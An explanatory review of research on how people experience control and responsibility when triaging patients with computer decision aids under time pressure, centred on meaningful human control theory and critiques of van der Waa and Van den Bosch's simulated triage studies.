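# Experienced control and felt responsibility when people decide with machines under time pressure

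## What it means to feel in control and responsible when a machine helps decide

People now make many urgent decisions with machines. A program recommends which patient to treat first, or a robot searches a burning building while a firefighter supervises from outside. These machines are decision aids, which give information or advice, or make some of the decisions in a task they share with a person. Researchers can measure how fast and accurate the person and machine are together, and can ask the person how much control they had, how responsible they felt, how rushed they were and whether the choices troubled them. The answers are sometimes inconsistent with one another or with what happened.

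Suppose a pandemic has filled a hospital and two patients need the last intensive-care bed. A program on the doctor's screen recommends the younger one and shows each patient's estimated chance of survival. More people are waiting, so the doctor has a few seconds to accept or reject the advice. The doctor accepts, and the other patient dies that night. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) built a simulated emergency unit to study choices like this one, with patients who grew sicker while they waited for a decision.

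### Four things that can come apart

The doctor had control in one sense, because they could press a button to reject the program's advice. By a NATO research group's stricter definition, which van der Waa and colleagues cite, people have meaningful control when they can make an informed choice early enough to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't want. A doctor who cannot find out in five seconds why the program prefers the younger patient can refuse the advice but has very little information for deciding whether to do so.

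Experienced control, which some papers call subjective control, is how much control the doctor reports having had over the decisions. It can be higher or lower than the control the doctor actually had. A doctor who presses "accept" forty times in an hour may feel fully in charge even though the program in effect decides every case. Another doctor, who told the program beforehand which patients to prioritize and then only watched, may feel powerless even though the program assigned every bed according to those instructions.

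Felt responsibility is how responsible the doctor says they feel for the decision or its outcome. People can feel responsible for a death they could not have prevented, or feel little responsibility for one they could have, so some researchers calculate how much the person contributed to a result and compare the feeling with that.

Attributed responsibility is how responsible other people judge the doctor, the machine or the hospital to be. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports experiments in which 780 laypeople read stories about an AI triage system that misjudged a patient, who then died. Readers rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. In the first experiment, with 260 readers, the nurse either had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had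 no part once the system was running. Ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two versions, and both differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large gap. Ratings of the AI system barely changed across the three versions.

Regulators and scholars treat the difference between approving every decision and only being able to intervene as important, but it seems not to have affected these readers' judgments. However, the readers were judging fictional people without time pressure, and nobody questioned real nurses. A nurse who could only intervene might feel far less responsible than one who approved each case, and would then face the same blame with less sense of having made the decision.

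### Pressure, discomfort, trust, reliance and performance

Time pressure means having less time than a careful decision needs. An experimenter can impose it with a countdown or a fast stream of patients, and participants can report how pressed they feel. Both the imposed and the reported pressure are worth recording, because a beginner may feel more pressure than a veteran under the same countdown.

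Moral discomfort is unease about a decision because of what it does to others, or because one would be reluctant to make it in real life. It differs from difficulty, since a doctor can struggle to choose a drug dose without any moral unease, or assign the last hospital bed in two seconds and feel uneasy about it for weeks.

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the machine will help in an uncertain situation, whereas reliance is behaviour. Trust has at least two parts: capacity trust, the belief that the machine is competent, and moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may have to rely on a system that they do not much trust. Conversely, students in the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied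 on the experts less, because they faced fewer social barriers to asking the AI. A doctor with five seconds to decide might also rely on the machine over a more trusted colleague, because no colleague can answer that fast.

Performance is how well the task went: how many patients survived, how quickly the team worked, how many decisions fitted the guidelines.

Researchers measure these experiences in four main ways. The most common for feelings and attitudes is the agreement scale. A participant reads a statement such as "I felt uncomfortable during (some) decisions I made" and marks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Good scales exist for trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form, and scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was. The review also warns that a high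 or low trust score alone cannot show good judgement. For control, by contrast, van der Waa and colleagues knew of no validated questionnaire, so they wrote eight statements of their own.

Interviews let people explain their numbers. They take hours, so the samples stay small, and the interviewer's questions can steer the answers.

The best evidence of reliance is logged behaviour. Usually, a person decides alone, sees the machine's advice, and decides again, while software counts how often the decision changes. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians changed a dose of fluid or vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion.

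That figure shows influence but not whether the influence was good. Raees and Papangelis therefore separate over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Their literature search returned 729 results, but only 22 were studies that measured this distinction objectively. Twenty of those tested novices, so there is little evidence about experts under pressure.

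The fourth source is outcomes, which are hard to use in the case of the last bed because counting errors requires a right answer. If the guidelines do not settle which of two patients should get the bed, nobody can call the doctor's choice over-reliance in the strict sense. It is still possible to check whether the doctor looked at anything before agreeing. In a broader sense, over-reliance means following a machine's advice or decision when it is wrong or when the person has not checked it, so it also covers a doctor who agrees without looking at anything.

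### Same people, separate groups, and answers given afterwards

To test whether doctors feel more in control when a program advises them than when it decides alone, an experimenter can have every doctor work both ways and compare each doctor's two ratings (a within-subjects design). A doctor who rates everything highly does so both times, so the habit cancels out. This design needs fewer participants than testing separate groups, which helps because doctors are hard to recruit. But by the second round, participants may have learned, become tired, or guessed what the experimenter hopes to see, so experimenters usually vary the order from one participant to the next.

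The other option is a between-subjects design, which assigns each person to only one version and compares the groups. This removes order effects, but it also removes the common standard of comparison, which can produce absurd results. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, asked 527 people to rate the size of a single number on an unnumbered slider. On average, those who saw −2 rated it larger (2.37) than those who saw 2 rated theirs (1.58), on a range from 1 to 10. Presumably nobody in the study believed that −2 is larger than 2. The most likely explanation is that −2 made people think of negative numbers, among which it does not look so small.

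In Birnbaum's 1999 study, separate groups rated 9 as larger than 221. Leong and colleagues reproduced this result on Birnbaum's scale of 1 to 10, where about half of the people who saw the number 9 answered "9". With a slider, people correctly rated 221 as larger. Comparing separate groups can therefore detect a large real difference. It is most likely to mislead when the difference is small or when each condition suggests its own standard of comparison, and control over a machine seems to be such a case. A person who has only watched the program decide may compare it with other software and report a fair amount of control. A person who decided with its advice may compare that with deciding alone and report the same amount.

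Each reader in the blame study above saw only one of the two nurses, either the one who authorises or the one who can step in, and this could explain some of the readers' apparent indifference.

Both designs usually share the weakness of asking their questions after the task is over. One number then has to cover dozens of decisions, and participants may already know how the patients fared, which can change how much control they remember having. People are also poor at reporting what influenced them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested this with 86 intensive-care doctors, each of whom prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the doctor saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had given,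 an AI's suggestion, or the suggestion with a simple explanation.

The AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors without it prescribed. When the suggestion came with an explanation, the average shift was 85 millilitres an hour. The doctors later rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely each doctor had followed the explained suggestions, and Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to assess explanations.

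Their result bears on some ratings more than others. To answer "Was the explanation useful to you?", people must partly judge what caused their own behaviour, and they can be wrong about that. To answer "Did you feel rushed?", they report an experience, on which they are the best authority available, even if memory blurs it. Ratings of control fall in between. They are some evidence of how the work felt, but they need support from the logs when used as evidence of who actually determined the outcome.

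Asking participants more often leaves them less to remember. In the preliminary study of *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants reported their trust after every decision, so the experimenters could test whether each report predicted a switch to the AI's answer on the next problem. But reporting this often interrupts participants after every decision, which is hard to combine with real time pressure.

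### Meaningful human control

Much of the interest in what operators feel comes from a debate among diplomats and campaigners in the 2010s about weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets by themselves. Critics doubted that such machines could tell civilians from combatants, and some held that no machine should make life-and-death decisions, however good it became. Another worry was a responsibility gap, meaning that after an unlawful killing there might be nobody whom a court, or anyone else, could fairly hold responsible. The campaign group Article 36 condensed these concerns into the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should keep meaningful control of decisions about lethal force and so stay morally responsible for them.

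The principle of meaningful human control won wide agreement, perhaps partly because nobody had said exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls nothing that matters. They built on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let that process include machines, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

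The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if things were different. One example is an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A triage program that picked the right patients only because they had all come by ambulance would fail in the same way, however good its record.

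The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. This understanding can come well before the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be in no state to choose anything at the time of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

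The same person has to understand the machine's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone has behaved more or less reasonably, yet there is still a responsibility gap. The same could easily happen between a hospital's IT staff and its doctors.

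Neither condition requires a human to approve each act as it happens. On this point the two philosophers disagree with critics such as Peter Asaro, who wants a human decision shortly before every attack. The conditions also do not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is guilty. Since people disagree about whose reasons are relevant, they can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given system satisfies it.

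Lay judgements only partly match the theory. In the second experiment of *In the loop, out of sync*, 520 people read stories in which the triage system either met the tracking and tracing conditions or violated them. They held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system violated the conditions, though this explained only about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. The violations had no detectable effect on ratings of the nurse.

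The conditions for meaningful human control concern systems and chains of people, but there are two reasons to ask operators what they experienced. First, their experience bears on the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that, however strict the legal duty, a system may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not perceive its actions as theirs. They call for psychological research into whether people are able and motivated to do their part. Second, a requirement cannot be enforced unless it can be measured. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed three measures: the control that people in the team report, how well the team's behaviour fits the written ethical guidelines, and how well it fits the people's own moral values. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) discussed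 the measurement problem with five experts and concluded that good results can support a claim of control, but that one must also find out the reasons behind them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people can oversee and override high-risk systems, which under Annex III include those used for emergency patient triage. Lawmakers have postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

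Some of the operators' answers are better evidence than others of whether any such requirement is met. A doctor can feel completely in charge of a program that is detecting snow, so a high rating of control is weak evidence of tracking. A low rating of responsibility is more informative. If the doctor does not feel answerable for who got the last bed, somebody else in the chain has to, and an investigator can ask whether anybody does.

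## Seven health professionals triage patients with a computer partner

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues had seven health professionals in the Netherlands triage patients for a limited number of beds in a simulated emergency unit, then asked how responsible they had felt for the patients. Each expert spent about two hours with an interviewer. They sorted one group of patients alone, then worked through three more rounds with a computer program that had a different role in each. The researchers wanted to know how much control people experienced in each arrangement and whether explanations from the program helped. They called the study exploratory. The experts thought aloud as they worked, and the interviews mattered more than the small amount of numerical data.

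Four of the seven had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. The researchers found them through personal and professional contacts. They call all seven ambulance nurses in the introduction, but their sample description does not mention ambulance work.

### The simulated ward

The screen showed waiting patients on the left, a plan of the hospital on the right, and a count of occupied beds, recoveries and deaths along the top. The expert could look up each patient's age, profession, marital status, symptoms and general fitness, then send the patient to intensive care for the most care, to the general ward for a moderate amount, or home for none. The patient's health then rose or fell according to a simple formula that combined the severity of the symptoms, the patient's fitness and the care received. The simulation ran much faster than a real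 hospital, so the experts could soon see the results of their choices.

After several pilot runs, the researchers arranged the patients so that more than one would need the last free bed. Speed also mattered morally, because patients got no care until somebody made a decision about them, and they grew sicker while they waited. Time spent studying one patient therefore delayed care for the others.

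The experts received medical and ethical guidelines based on real Dutch ones. They were to follow their own moral values when the guidelines did not settle a case or seemed wrong for it.

In the first round, the experts triaged 16 patients without a program. They then rated how well the simulation matched their own idea of triage, and how well its stresses matched what they would expect in reality. Both ratings averaged about 76 out of 100, although two experts thought the patients arrived too fast. These ratings are reasonably good for a simple simulation, but the experts gave them before working with a program, so they don't measure how realistic the partnership was.

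### Three ways to share the patients

The designs came from earlier work, *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*, which proposed a common way to describe how people and machines can divide moral decisions. For the experiment, van der Waa and colleagues built a simple rule-based program for each design.

In the advice design, the program recommended a type of care for each patient and showed the estimated chance of survival under each option. The expert made every decision and could ignore the advice. The researchers based the recommendations on the answers of ten people without medical expertise, who said where they would send each patient if there were no shortage of beds. The program recommended the most popular answer, or the next most popular if no bed of that type was free. It could show its confidence level and which features of the patient had most influenced the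 recommendation. If the expert went against the advice, the program showed why it had not recommended the expert's choice.

In the divided-work design, the program handled some patients and passed others to the expert. Before the round, the expert answered four questions about whom to prioritize: people over or under 60, people with or without a medical profession, men or women, and people with or without children. The expert could answer "no priority" to any of them. The program then gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms or 1 for mild symptoms. For each stated preference, it added 0.25 if the patient fitted it and subtracted 0.25 if not. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

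Suppose an expert's only preferences are to prioritize people under 60 and people with a medical profession. A severely ill 70-year-old teacher scores 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.5, and a 40-year-old nurse with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Both qualify for intensive care, but if only one bed is left, the program has no basis for choosing between them. In the divided-work design, it then passed both patients to the expert. The expert could see in the patient list who was assigned to whom, change any assignment at any time, and ask the program to explain an assignment or a decision it planned to make.

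The pre-instructed design used the same four answers and the same scores, but the program decided about everyone. It waited a fixed time for each patient and then acted. In a tie, the bed went to the first patient. The expert could watch and ask for explanations, but could not stop or reverse anything. In principle, the expert keeps control in this design by correcting the instructions before the next shift. In the experiment this was the last round, so nobody could correct them.

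The instructions were also crude. The patient's general fitness affected who recovered in the simulation, and the experts could see it on the screen, but the score did not include it. An expert who cared about fitness could act on it in the advice design but could not tell the program about it in the other two designs.

### Eight statements, none of them about control

After each round with a program, the experts rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the statements in shortened form.

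| | Statement | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It was difficult to keep an overview of patients and resources | Workload and overview |
| 2 | I experienced time pressure | Time pressure |
| 3 | I felt responsible for the patients' well-being | Felt responsibility |
| 4 | I decided under inconclusive guidelines | Clarity of the rules |
| 5 | I made decisions I would not want to make in real life | Moral discomfort |
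| 6 | I felt uncomfortable during some of my decisions | Discomfort, moral or other |
| 7 | My decisions mostly led to a good division of care for patients | Quality of decisions |
| 8 | My decisions mostly led to a good division of care for all patients | Quality of decisions |

Van der Waa and colleagues present this as a questionnaire about control, but none of its statements is about whether the person felt in control. Some concern conditions that make control easier or harder, such as time and overview, and others concern its possible effects, such as responsibility. The conditions and effects can vary separately, so a doctor in a crowded ward may lose the overview, feel badly rushed and still feel that every decision is theirs. Van der Waa and colleagues used the answers to start discussion in the interviews and did not treat the questionnaire as a finished scale, so their findings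 about control are based on what the experts told them.

The wording also causes a problem in the pre-instructed design, because statements 4 to 8 all refer to decisions the participant made, and participants made none in that round. An expert who disagreed with statement 6 might have been quite comfortable, or might have meant that there were no such decisions.

*Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapted the questionnaire to a rescue task and added the missing statement, "I can feel control over the system." But its main result averages five statements, only one of which is about control.

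### Who felt responsible

After the advice round, four experts rated the statement about responsibility 5 and the other three rated it 4. Van der Waa and colleagues report an average of 4.58. They describe the average after the divided-work round, 4.16, as slightly lower.

One expert missed the divided-work round because of a technical problem. The figure of 4.16 fits six answers that add up to 25. After the advice round, the same six people must have given a total of 27 or 28 points, depending on the absent expert's answer. The fall is two or three points across six people, and one or two experts in a different mood could have caused it. The experts did not rate the eight statements after the solo round, which would have helped to show how much responsibility they felt without any program.

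Van der Waa and colleagues report that the experts felt least responsible in the pre-instructed round, but they give no average and base this on what the experts said. One expert did "not feel part of a team" because they had no role in the decisions. In general, the experts felt responsible for the decisions they had made themselves but not for the program's, even though the researchers had told them to be critical because the program's behaviour was their responsibility too.

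This complicates the idea of meaningful human control. Van der Waa and colleagues hold that a program that makes every decision can still do well on their three measures, for example when people gave it instructions and can see it following them. The experts in the pre-instructed round had given the instructions and could watch the results, but they still did not regard the decisions as theirs. A hospital using this design could not assume that the doctor who filled in the form would see themselves as the responsible person the tracing condition requires.

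The order of the rounds weakens the comparison. Everybody worked alone first, then with advice, then with divided work, and only watched at the end. The program's share of the decisions therefore grew as the experts became more practised and, probably, more tired. They may also have lost interest in the fate of invented patients over two hours. Any of these changes could lower felt responsibility regardless of the design, and they could easily account for the small drop from 4.58 to 4.16. They are a less likely explanation for the change in the last round, because the experts themselves gave the loss of their role as the reason.

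### The option to overrule

In the advice round, the experts found the work difficult and strenuous, and worried that patients would deteriorate while they decided. Most still said they could cope, partly because the survival figures saved them time, and overall they reported adequate control.

Their experience of divided work was more mixed. Everyone valued the option to overrule the program's assignments and said that it added to their control. But five agreed, one of them completely, that it was difficult to keep an overview. Whenever the program put a patient in intensive care there was one bed fewer for the expert's own patients, so these experts felt they had to watch the program's patients as well. Three stressed that this left too much pressure for adequate control. Two others felt no such pressure. They had noticed that the program followed their stated values, and so they left it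 alone and concentrated on their own cases. (Five and two make seven, and only six people took part in this round, so at least one of the counts is wrong.)

The experts valued this power but did not always want to use it. Two said that reviewing the explanations took too long, and they left patients with the program without looking at its reasons. Another deliberately left patients with it so that they would get care sooner. This can be sensible when waiting does harm, but it also means that a person can report having control because of an option they have no time to use properly. The statements and interviews cannot show how often an expert would have noticed a bad decision in time to reverse it.

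All the experts were uneasy in the pre-instructed round. They disliked being unable to overrule the program, and some also disliked how fast the patients came. Several lost the motivation to supervise. Two said the program had kept to their instructions and three said they understood its reasoning, which made them trust it. One expert added that understanding the program did not mean always agreeing with its decisions.

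### Instructions given beforehand

None of the experts felt they had exercised control by answering the four questions, although their answers went into the scores of every patient the program handled. Van der Waa and colleagues attribute this to timing. Taking a patient back from the program has an immediate, visible effect, while the effect of answering a questionnaire comes later and is harder to recognise. They conclude that people feel less control and less responsibility the longer the consequences of their control take to appear.

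This is plausible, but the study did not isolate delay. The experts answered the questions before the divided-work round, so their answers took effect within the same two-hour session, while the instructions for a real system might be weeks old. The two forms of control also differed in other ways. An expert who took a patient back was deciding about one person whose details were on the screen, and could undo the decision. The four answers applied to every patient and were worth a quarter of a point each, and the experts could not revise them. A doctor who could rewrite detailed instructions after every shift might feel much more in control, even with a longer delay.

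As a remedy, Van der Waa and colleagues suggested that the machine explain what a person's instructions will lead to when the effects come late. Zhang tested this with 34 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, recruited on the Delft campus and through personal contacts. Each played the leader of a rescue team after a disaster. They ranked five characteristics of victims, including age, level of injury and how hard the person was to reach, by importance and stated a preference on each. A robot then chose whom to rescue, and the leader could only watch. For half of the participants, the robot also explained which victim it would rescue next, why, and how a different ranking would have changed its choice.

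Zhang paused the task three times to ask participants what was happening, why, and what the robot would do next. Participants who had received explanations answered 40% of the questions about what it would do next correctly, compared with 26% for those who had not. But they did not feel more in control of the robot. Their average rating on the five statements about control was 3.10 out of 5, compared with 3.12 without explanations.

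With 17 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, because the spread of the scores is compatible with a gain of about 0.4 points. Four participants said they had missed part of the information, so the study may not have fully tested the explanations. Participants who understood the situation better did tend to report more control (a correlation of 0.50), but so did people who often played computer games (3.44 against 2.96), so some of them may simply have been more comfortable with the task.

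Participants' comments to Zhang suggest a reason other than delay. Six felt they had too little part in the task, and one complained, "I could not override its choice of victim." A clear forecast would not change that. One participant who received no explanations did feel in control, because the robot's choices followed the moral settings and the results were satisfactory. Van der Waa's experts had noticed the same kind of agreement, but it gave them no sense of control. Perhaps professionals who make such decisions for a living expect more from "control" than students do, though neither study tested this.

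### Trusting the advice

The experts liked the advice design best, but van der Waa and colleagues give inconsistent counts of how many did. They report in one place that three of the seven preferred it and two more wanted to combine it with divided work, in another that all seven preferred it, and in a third that five ranked it first. Advice comes first in every count, so the overall preference is fairly certain, but the size of the majority is unclear. Six experts ranked the pre-instructed design last, and the seventh liked it only if the person could overrule the program. Four were also interested in divided work if the program were more mature, meaning that it should supply the statistics they had in the advice round.

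The health professionals gave good reasons for liking advice, saying that the computer did the calculations and the human made the moral decision. But the interviews also showed that they took the advice as confirmation when it matched their first opinion, and that many changed their minds when it did not. They assumed that the program represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked, "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice was in fact based on the choices of the ten people without medical expertise, who had been choosing as if beds were unlimited.

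Many of the experts gave up their own opinion for that of a small group of laypeople, yet in the same round the experts reported adequate control and judged their decisions to be in line with the guidelines and their own values. Van der Waa and colleagues did not count how often this deference happened or score the resulting decisions against the guidelines, so it is unknown how much harm it did, or whether the advice was sometimes better than the expert's first thought. But the experts rarely checked the program's reasons before following it, which is over-reliance in the broader sense.

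Related experiments tested deference more directly by including bad advice. In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (2023), van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues gave participants either sound or biased advice in a pandemic triage task. The study was exploratory, and its data suggested that people may not have had enough control to correct the bias. A thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), reached the same conclusion using advice without explanations. The two are similar enough that they may describe the same experiment, so they probably should not count as independent confirmation.

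### Explanations left unread

Van der Waa's experts hardly used the program's explanations, though explanations should protect people against bad advice. A doctor who sees that a program has relied on marital status, for example, can reject its recommendation. One expert said that "all that text took too much time to read", and several suggested pictures instead. In the pre-instructed round, the program moved too fast for the experts to supervise it well by reading: "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." All the experts said they learned more in that round from watching the program than from its explanations.

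An expert who stopped to read an explanation in the first two shared rounds of the simulation could see the delay harming the patients in the queue. The explanation might only confirm what the expert already believed. Skipping it was therefore reasonable for any single patient, even if skipping nearly all the explanations left the expert unable to judge the program.

Trust also kept people from reading the explanations. The expert who believed that the program represented other doctors said that this made explanations unnecessary. Experts most often asked for an explanation when the program disagreed with them, so a mistake they shared with it went unexamined. The program's design reinforced this by giving experts a reason to reconsider when they went against its advice, but no comparable argument against the advice when they accepted it. Such a prompt can catch an expert's slip but does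 little to catch the program's mistakes.

After the rounds, the experts called the explanations useful. Much of the change came from having more time. During the interview no patients were waiting, and the experts could finally read the explanations, using screenshots, as they rated each type. They were judging how the explanations might have helped, so their answers shouldn't be taken as reports of help received. Even so, they rated the types of explanation in the advice round only 3.38 out of 5 on average, not far above neutral.

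Van der Waa and colleagues report that the five experts who read explanations in the pre-instructed round gave an average rating of 3.67 to a statement that explanations helped them understand causes. This figure is doubtful too, because five whole-number answers cannot average 3.67, though six can.

The experts blamed time pressure for the unread explanations, and van der Waa and colleagues suspected excessive trust as well. The study cannot separate these causes because patients kept coming quickly in every round, with no slower version for comparison. Thinking aloud may have added to the load, since people had to talk while they read and decided.

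In a slow pilot for Zhang's thesis, all four participants answered the first set of questions about the situation perfectly, so Zhang added victims and made the robot faster. Some participants in the faster version missed parts of the explanations, but nobody compared the two speeds under otherwise equal conditions.

In a follow-up triage study that also measured outcomes, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) argue that people who must decide quickly have little chance to assess what a machine proposes, and that having time to monitor the machine strengthens their feeling of control. To test that claim, an experimenter must vary the time limit, for instance by giving people either 4 or 15 seconds to decide on a drone strike.

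## Twenty-one volunteers repeat the triage task with outcomes measured

In February 2021, three months after the health professionals' sessions, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) gave the triage task to 21 people with no medical background. This time the researchers counted how many simulated patients survived and how many decisions fitted the guidelines, to compare how the work felt with how it turned out. They mainly wanted to find out whether their measures of meaningful human control were practical, and their secondary aim was to compare the three ways of sharing the patients.

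The Netherlands was then in the middle of its second wave of covid-19. People feared "code black", the point at which hospitals could no longer give new patients normal care. The country never reached that point, but the government had prepared a protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds. The researchers thought the heated public argument about it would help participants take an imaginary hospital seriously.

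The volunteers were 11 women and 10 men aged 19 to 47, with an average age of 27. All had higher education and were comfortable with technology, and the researchers excluded anyone who studied or worked in medicine. Each volunteer played the physician on duty, with three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited treatment at home. Sixteen patients arrived in each round, and more of them were severely ill than intensive care could hold.

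Everyone worked alone first, then did the rounds with advice, with divided work and with a pre-instructed program in random order. This avoids the fixed order that weakened the earlier study, but the solo round still came first, so practice could explain any improvement over it. Each round had its own series of 16 patients, the same for every participant. The researchers made the four series similar, but if one had easier cases, the design paired with it would have looked better for all 21 people.

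### How the program scored a patient

After the solo round, each volunteer answered much the same questions about priority as the professionals had, on age, gender, family situation and profession. The software turned the answers into a personal program, which worked for that volunteer in the divided-work and pre-instructed rounds. (In the advice round, the program drew on data about other patients, and the researchers warned that its advice might contain errors.)

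The formula was more detailed than the one the professionals had used, and it included the patient's fitness. As before, patients got 1 to 3 points for the severity of their symptoms. Fitness, age, profession, gender and family situation each got a score between −1 and +1, and the program added the average of these five scores to the symptom points. A total of 3 or more meant intensive care, at least 2 but less than 3 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home. If no suitable bed was free, the patient got the next lower level of care.

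Van den Bosch and colleagues illustrate this with a participant who would prioritize older people, women, married people and care workers. Two patients arrive with moderate symptoms and low fitness. One is a single 28-year-old male librarian, and the other is a married 62-year-old female nurse from a nursing home.

| | Librarian, 28 | Nurse, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate symptoms | 2 | 2 |
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 |
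| Profession | −1 | +1 |
| Low fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gender | −1 | +1 |
| Family situation | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of the five characteristics | −4 | +3 |
| Sum divided by five | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Triage score | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Decision | Home | Ward |

The two patients are equally ill and equally unfit, so the participant's four preferences account for the whole 1.4-point gap between their scores. In the divided-work round, the program passed patients to the participant if their scores were within 0.5 of each other, or if it would have to give someone less care than their score called for. These two scores differ by more than 0.5, so with a ward bed free, the program would have decided both cases itself.

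If the participant had answered that none of the four characteristics should count, those few quick answers would have made the two patients change places. The program would have used the guidelines' own values for age and profession, which favour younger patients and care workers infected on duty. The librarian would have got +0.5 for age, −0.5 for fitness and 0 for everything else, so he would have scored 2.0 and gone to the ward. The nurse would have got −0.5 for age and −0.5 for fitness, so she would have scored 1.8 and gone home, unless she had caught the virus at work.

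### Three measures called control

The researchers, most of whom had worked on the earlier study, adopted the three-part measurement that van der Waa and colleagues had proposed and gave each part a name and a score.

The researchers measured experienced control, which they call subjective control, by averaging participants' responses to four questionnaire statements after each round. The software also showed participants four randomly chosen patients again, with the decision made about each, and asked them to rate how content they were with it.

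Normative control means that the team's decisions follow rules set by an outside authority. To score it, the researchers showed all 64 patient cards to an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience. For each card, the nurse judged whether each of the three options (intensive care, the ward or home) would comply with the guidelines. A team's score was the share of its 16 decisions that the nurse had marked as compliant.

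Moral control means that the team's decisions fit the participant's values, as stated in their answers about age, gender, family and profession. For a participant who gave priority to married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care counted as +1, to the ward as 0 and home as −1. The researchers averaged these scores over the 16 patients.

The scores measure less than their names suggest. A team may follow the guidelines by luck, or because the program follows them whatever the person does. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept this, and call compliance a weak measure that goes along with control without proving it. In the pre-instructed round, compliance gave no evidence of control, because the participant decided nothing during the round. The team's "normative control" score there compared a formula with a nurse's opinion.

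The researchers reused the eight questionnaire statements from the earlier study, none of which is about feeling in control, and split them into two scores. The control score combines the statements about overview, time pressure and a good division of care. The moral load score combines those about responsibility, inconclusive guidelines, reluctance and discomfort. The researchers define moral load as the effort that goes into considering and applying moral principles. Felt responsibility is therefore a quarter of the moral load score and time pressure a quarter of the control score, and the results don't report either separately.

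### Similar ratings, different results

| Measure | Difference between the four rounds | Test statistic | Chance of a difference this large if the rounds did not really differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral load | Lowest when the program decided alone | Chi-square 9.44 (19 people) | About 2% |
| Ratings of control | None reliable | Chi-square 6.17 (19 people) | About 10% |
| Contentment with decisions | None reliable | Chi-square 3.74 (21 people) | About 29% |
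| Decisions that fitted the guidelines | Most with divided work, fewest when people worked alone | F = 18.79 | Far below 1% |
| Decisions that fitted personal values | None reliable | F = 2.49 | About 9% |
| Surviving patients | Most with advice and with divided work | F = 33.7 | Far below 1% |

The researchers analyzed the ratings with the Friedman test, which ranks each person's answers across the four rounds and checks whether the same rounds consistently rank high or low. By convention, a difference counts as reliable if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The percentages in the table are derived from the reported statistics.

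The volunteers rated their control fairly positively after every round. They reported a reasonable overview of patients and beds, and thought they had mostly decided well. But the results depended heavily on the design. Overall, 54% of decisions fitted the guidelines. Teams that divided the patients did best, followed by people who decided with advice. The program deciding alone did not do reliably better than the volunteers did without it.

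More patients survived with advice and with divided work than in the solo and pre-instructed rounds. The sizes of the test statistics suggest that more patients probably survived with advice than with divided work, which would be the reverse of the order for compliance. Patients counted as surviving if they were alive after one simulated day under a health formula that the researchers invented to give plausible feedback and for which they claim no medical validity.

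A hospital manager who had only the questionnaires would have little reason to prefer any of the designs, or even to buy the program. With the survival figures, the manager would choose advice or divided work. The volunteers' feelings may not have matched the results because each volunteer could see how many patients had died in the round, but not how many would have died under another design.

The evidence for the separation is weaker than it first looks, because finding no difference between the ratings does not show that they were equal. Chance would produce such a result one time in ten, which is close to the conventional limit for significance, and a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate difference in experienced control. The comparison is also between designs, so it does not show whether the patients of the people who felt most in control did best.

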